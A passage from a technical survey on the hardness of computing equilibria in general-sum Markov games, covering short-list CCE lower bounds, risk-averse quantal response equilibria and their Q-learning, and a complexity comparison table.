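The proof adapts an argument by Foster, Golowich and Kakade, in which two players repeat a one-shot game for a number of steps. A deviating player does not see the seed, but it can work out which policy on the list its opponent is following by watching the opponent's actions for a number of steps logarithmic in the list's length. It can then best-respond, so a short list can be a CCE only if some of its policies are close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, which is hard to find.

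Backward induction computes CCEs in discounted games in polynomial time, so Yorulmaz and colleagues are too broad when they summarise this lower bound as showing that no polynomial-time algorithm can. The policies from backward induction draw a new joint action at every step, and writing them as a list of independent profiles may take exponentially many entries. The lower bound applies to short lists, which independent learners produce in polynomial time.

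Yorulmaz and colleagues assume that End-of-the-Line takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$. This hypothesis is false, because the new 3-SAT algorithms also speed up End-of-the-Line. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a running time of $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for 3-SAT. The lower bound still holds under the weaker form of the hypothesis described earlier, because it uses the hypothesis only through Rubinstein's theorem on one-shot games.

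### Risk-averse players with bounded rationality

Another way around the hardness is to change the players' objectives. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) studies players who are risk-averse and have bounded rationality. They prepare for the possibility that the others will behave somewhat worse for them than expected, and they choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, every player responds to the others in this way.

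Such an equilibrium can be computed efficiently, whatever the payoffs, if the players are risk-averse enough and their choices random enough. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi prove this for one-shot games and finite-horizon Markov games, and they bound the number of samples needed when a generative model is available. They also argue that these equilibria fit observed human behaviour well.

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the idea to two-player, infinite-horizon discounted games. It replaces the Nash equilibrium in value iteration with a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. The resulting update is a contraction if the discount factor is below a bound that depends on how risk-averse and random the players are. A form of Q-learning then converges to an equilibrium in stationary policies.

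In the token game, random choices can make player 2's value less sensitive to small changes in player 1's estimates. Near the Nash equilibrium, a tiny change in those estimates can switch player 1's choice from keeping to sending, which raises player 2's value from 4 to 6. Suppose player 1 instead chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is the action's value. If the difference between the values of player 1's two actions changes by 0.01, player 2's value changes by at most 0.005 when $\tau=1$, but by up to about 0.5 when $\tau=0.01$. As $\tau$ decreases, the players become more rational and the update gets closer to the jump that makes ordinary value iteration fail.

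For the same reason, the method does not give a general way to approximate Nash equilibria. That would require making the players almost perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, which violates the conditions for efficient computation.

### Policy classes and equilibrium notions

The table compares the worst-case complexity of each combination in general-sum games. "Polynomial" means polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ as well, and a dash marks combinations that don't apply or that the results above don't cover.

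| Policies | Nash equilibrium | CCE | Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | PPAD-hard, even in turn-based games | PPAD-hard, even with a single controller | Q-learning converges for two players if γ is below a bound |
| Time-dependent Markov | PPAD-hard, even with one state | Polynomial by backward induction, or by SPoCMAR if the game is unknown | Efficient with a finite horizon, if players are risk-averse and random enough |
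| History-dependent | PPAD-hard, even if rewards stop after one step | Polynomial, including V-learning for unknown games | – |
| Stationary profile drawn once from a shared seed | – | Polynomial with a single controller | – |
| Time-dependent profile drawn once from a short list | – | Quasi-polynomial for fixed γ; not polynomial under the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD | – |
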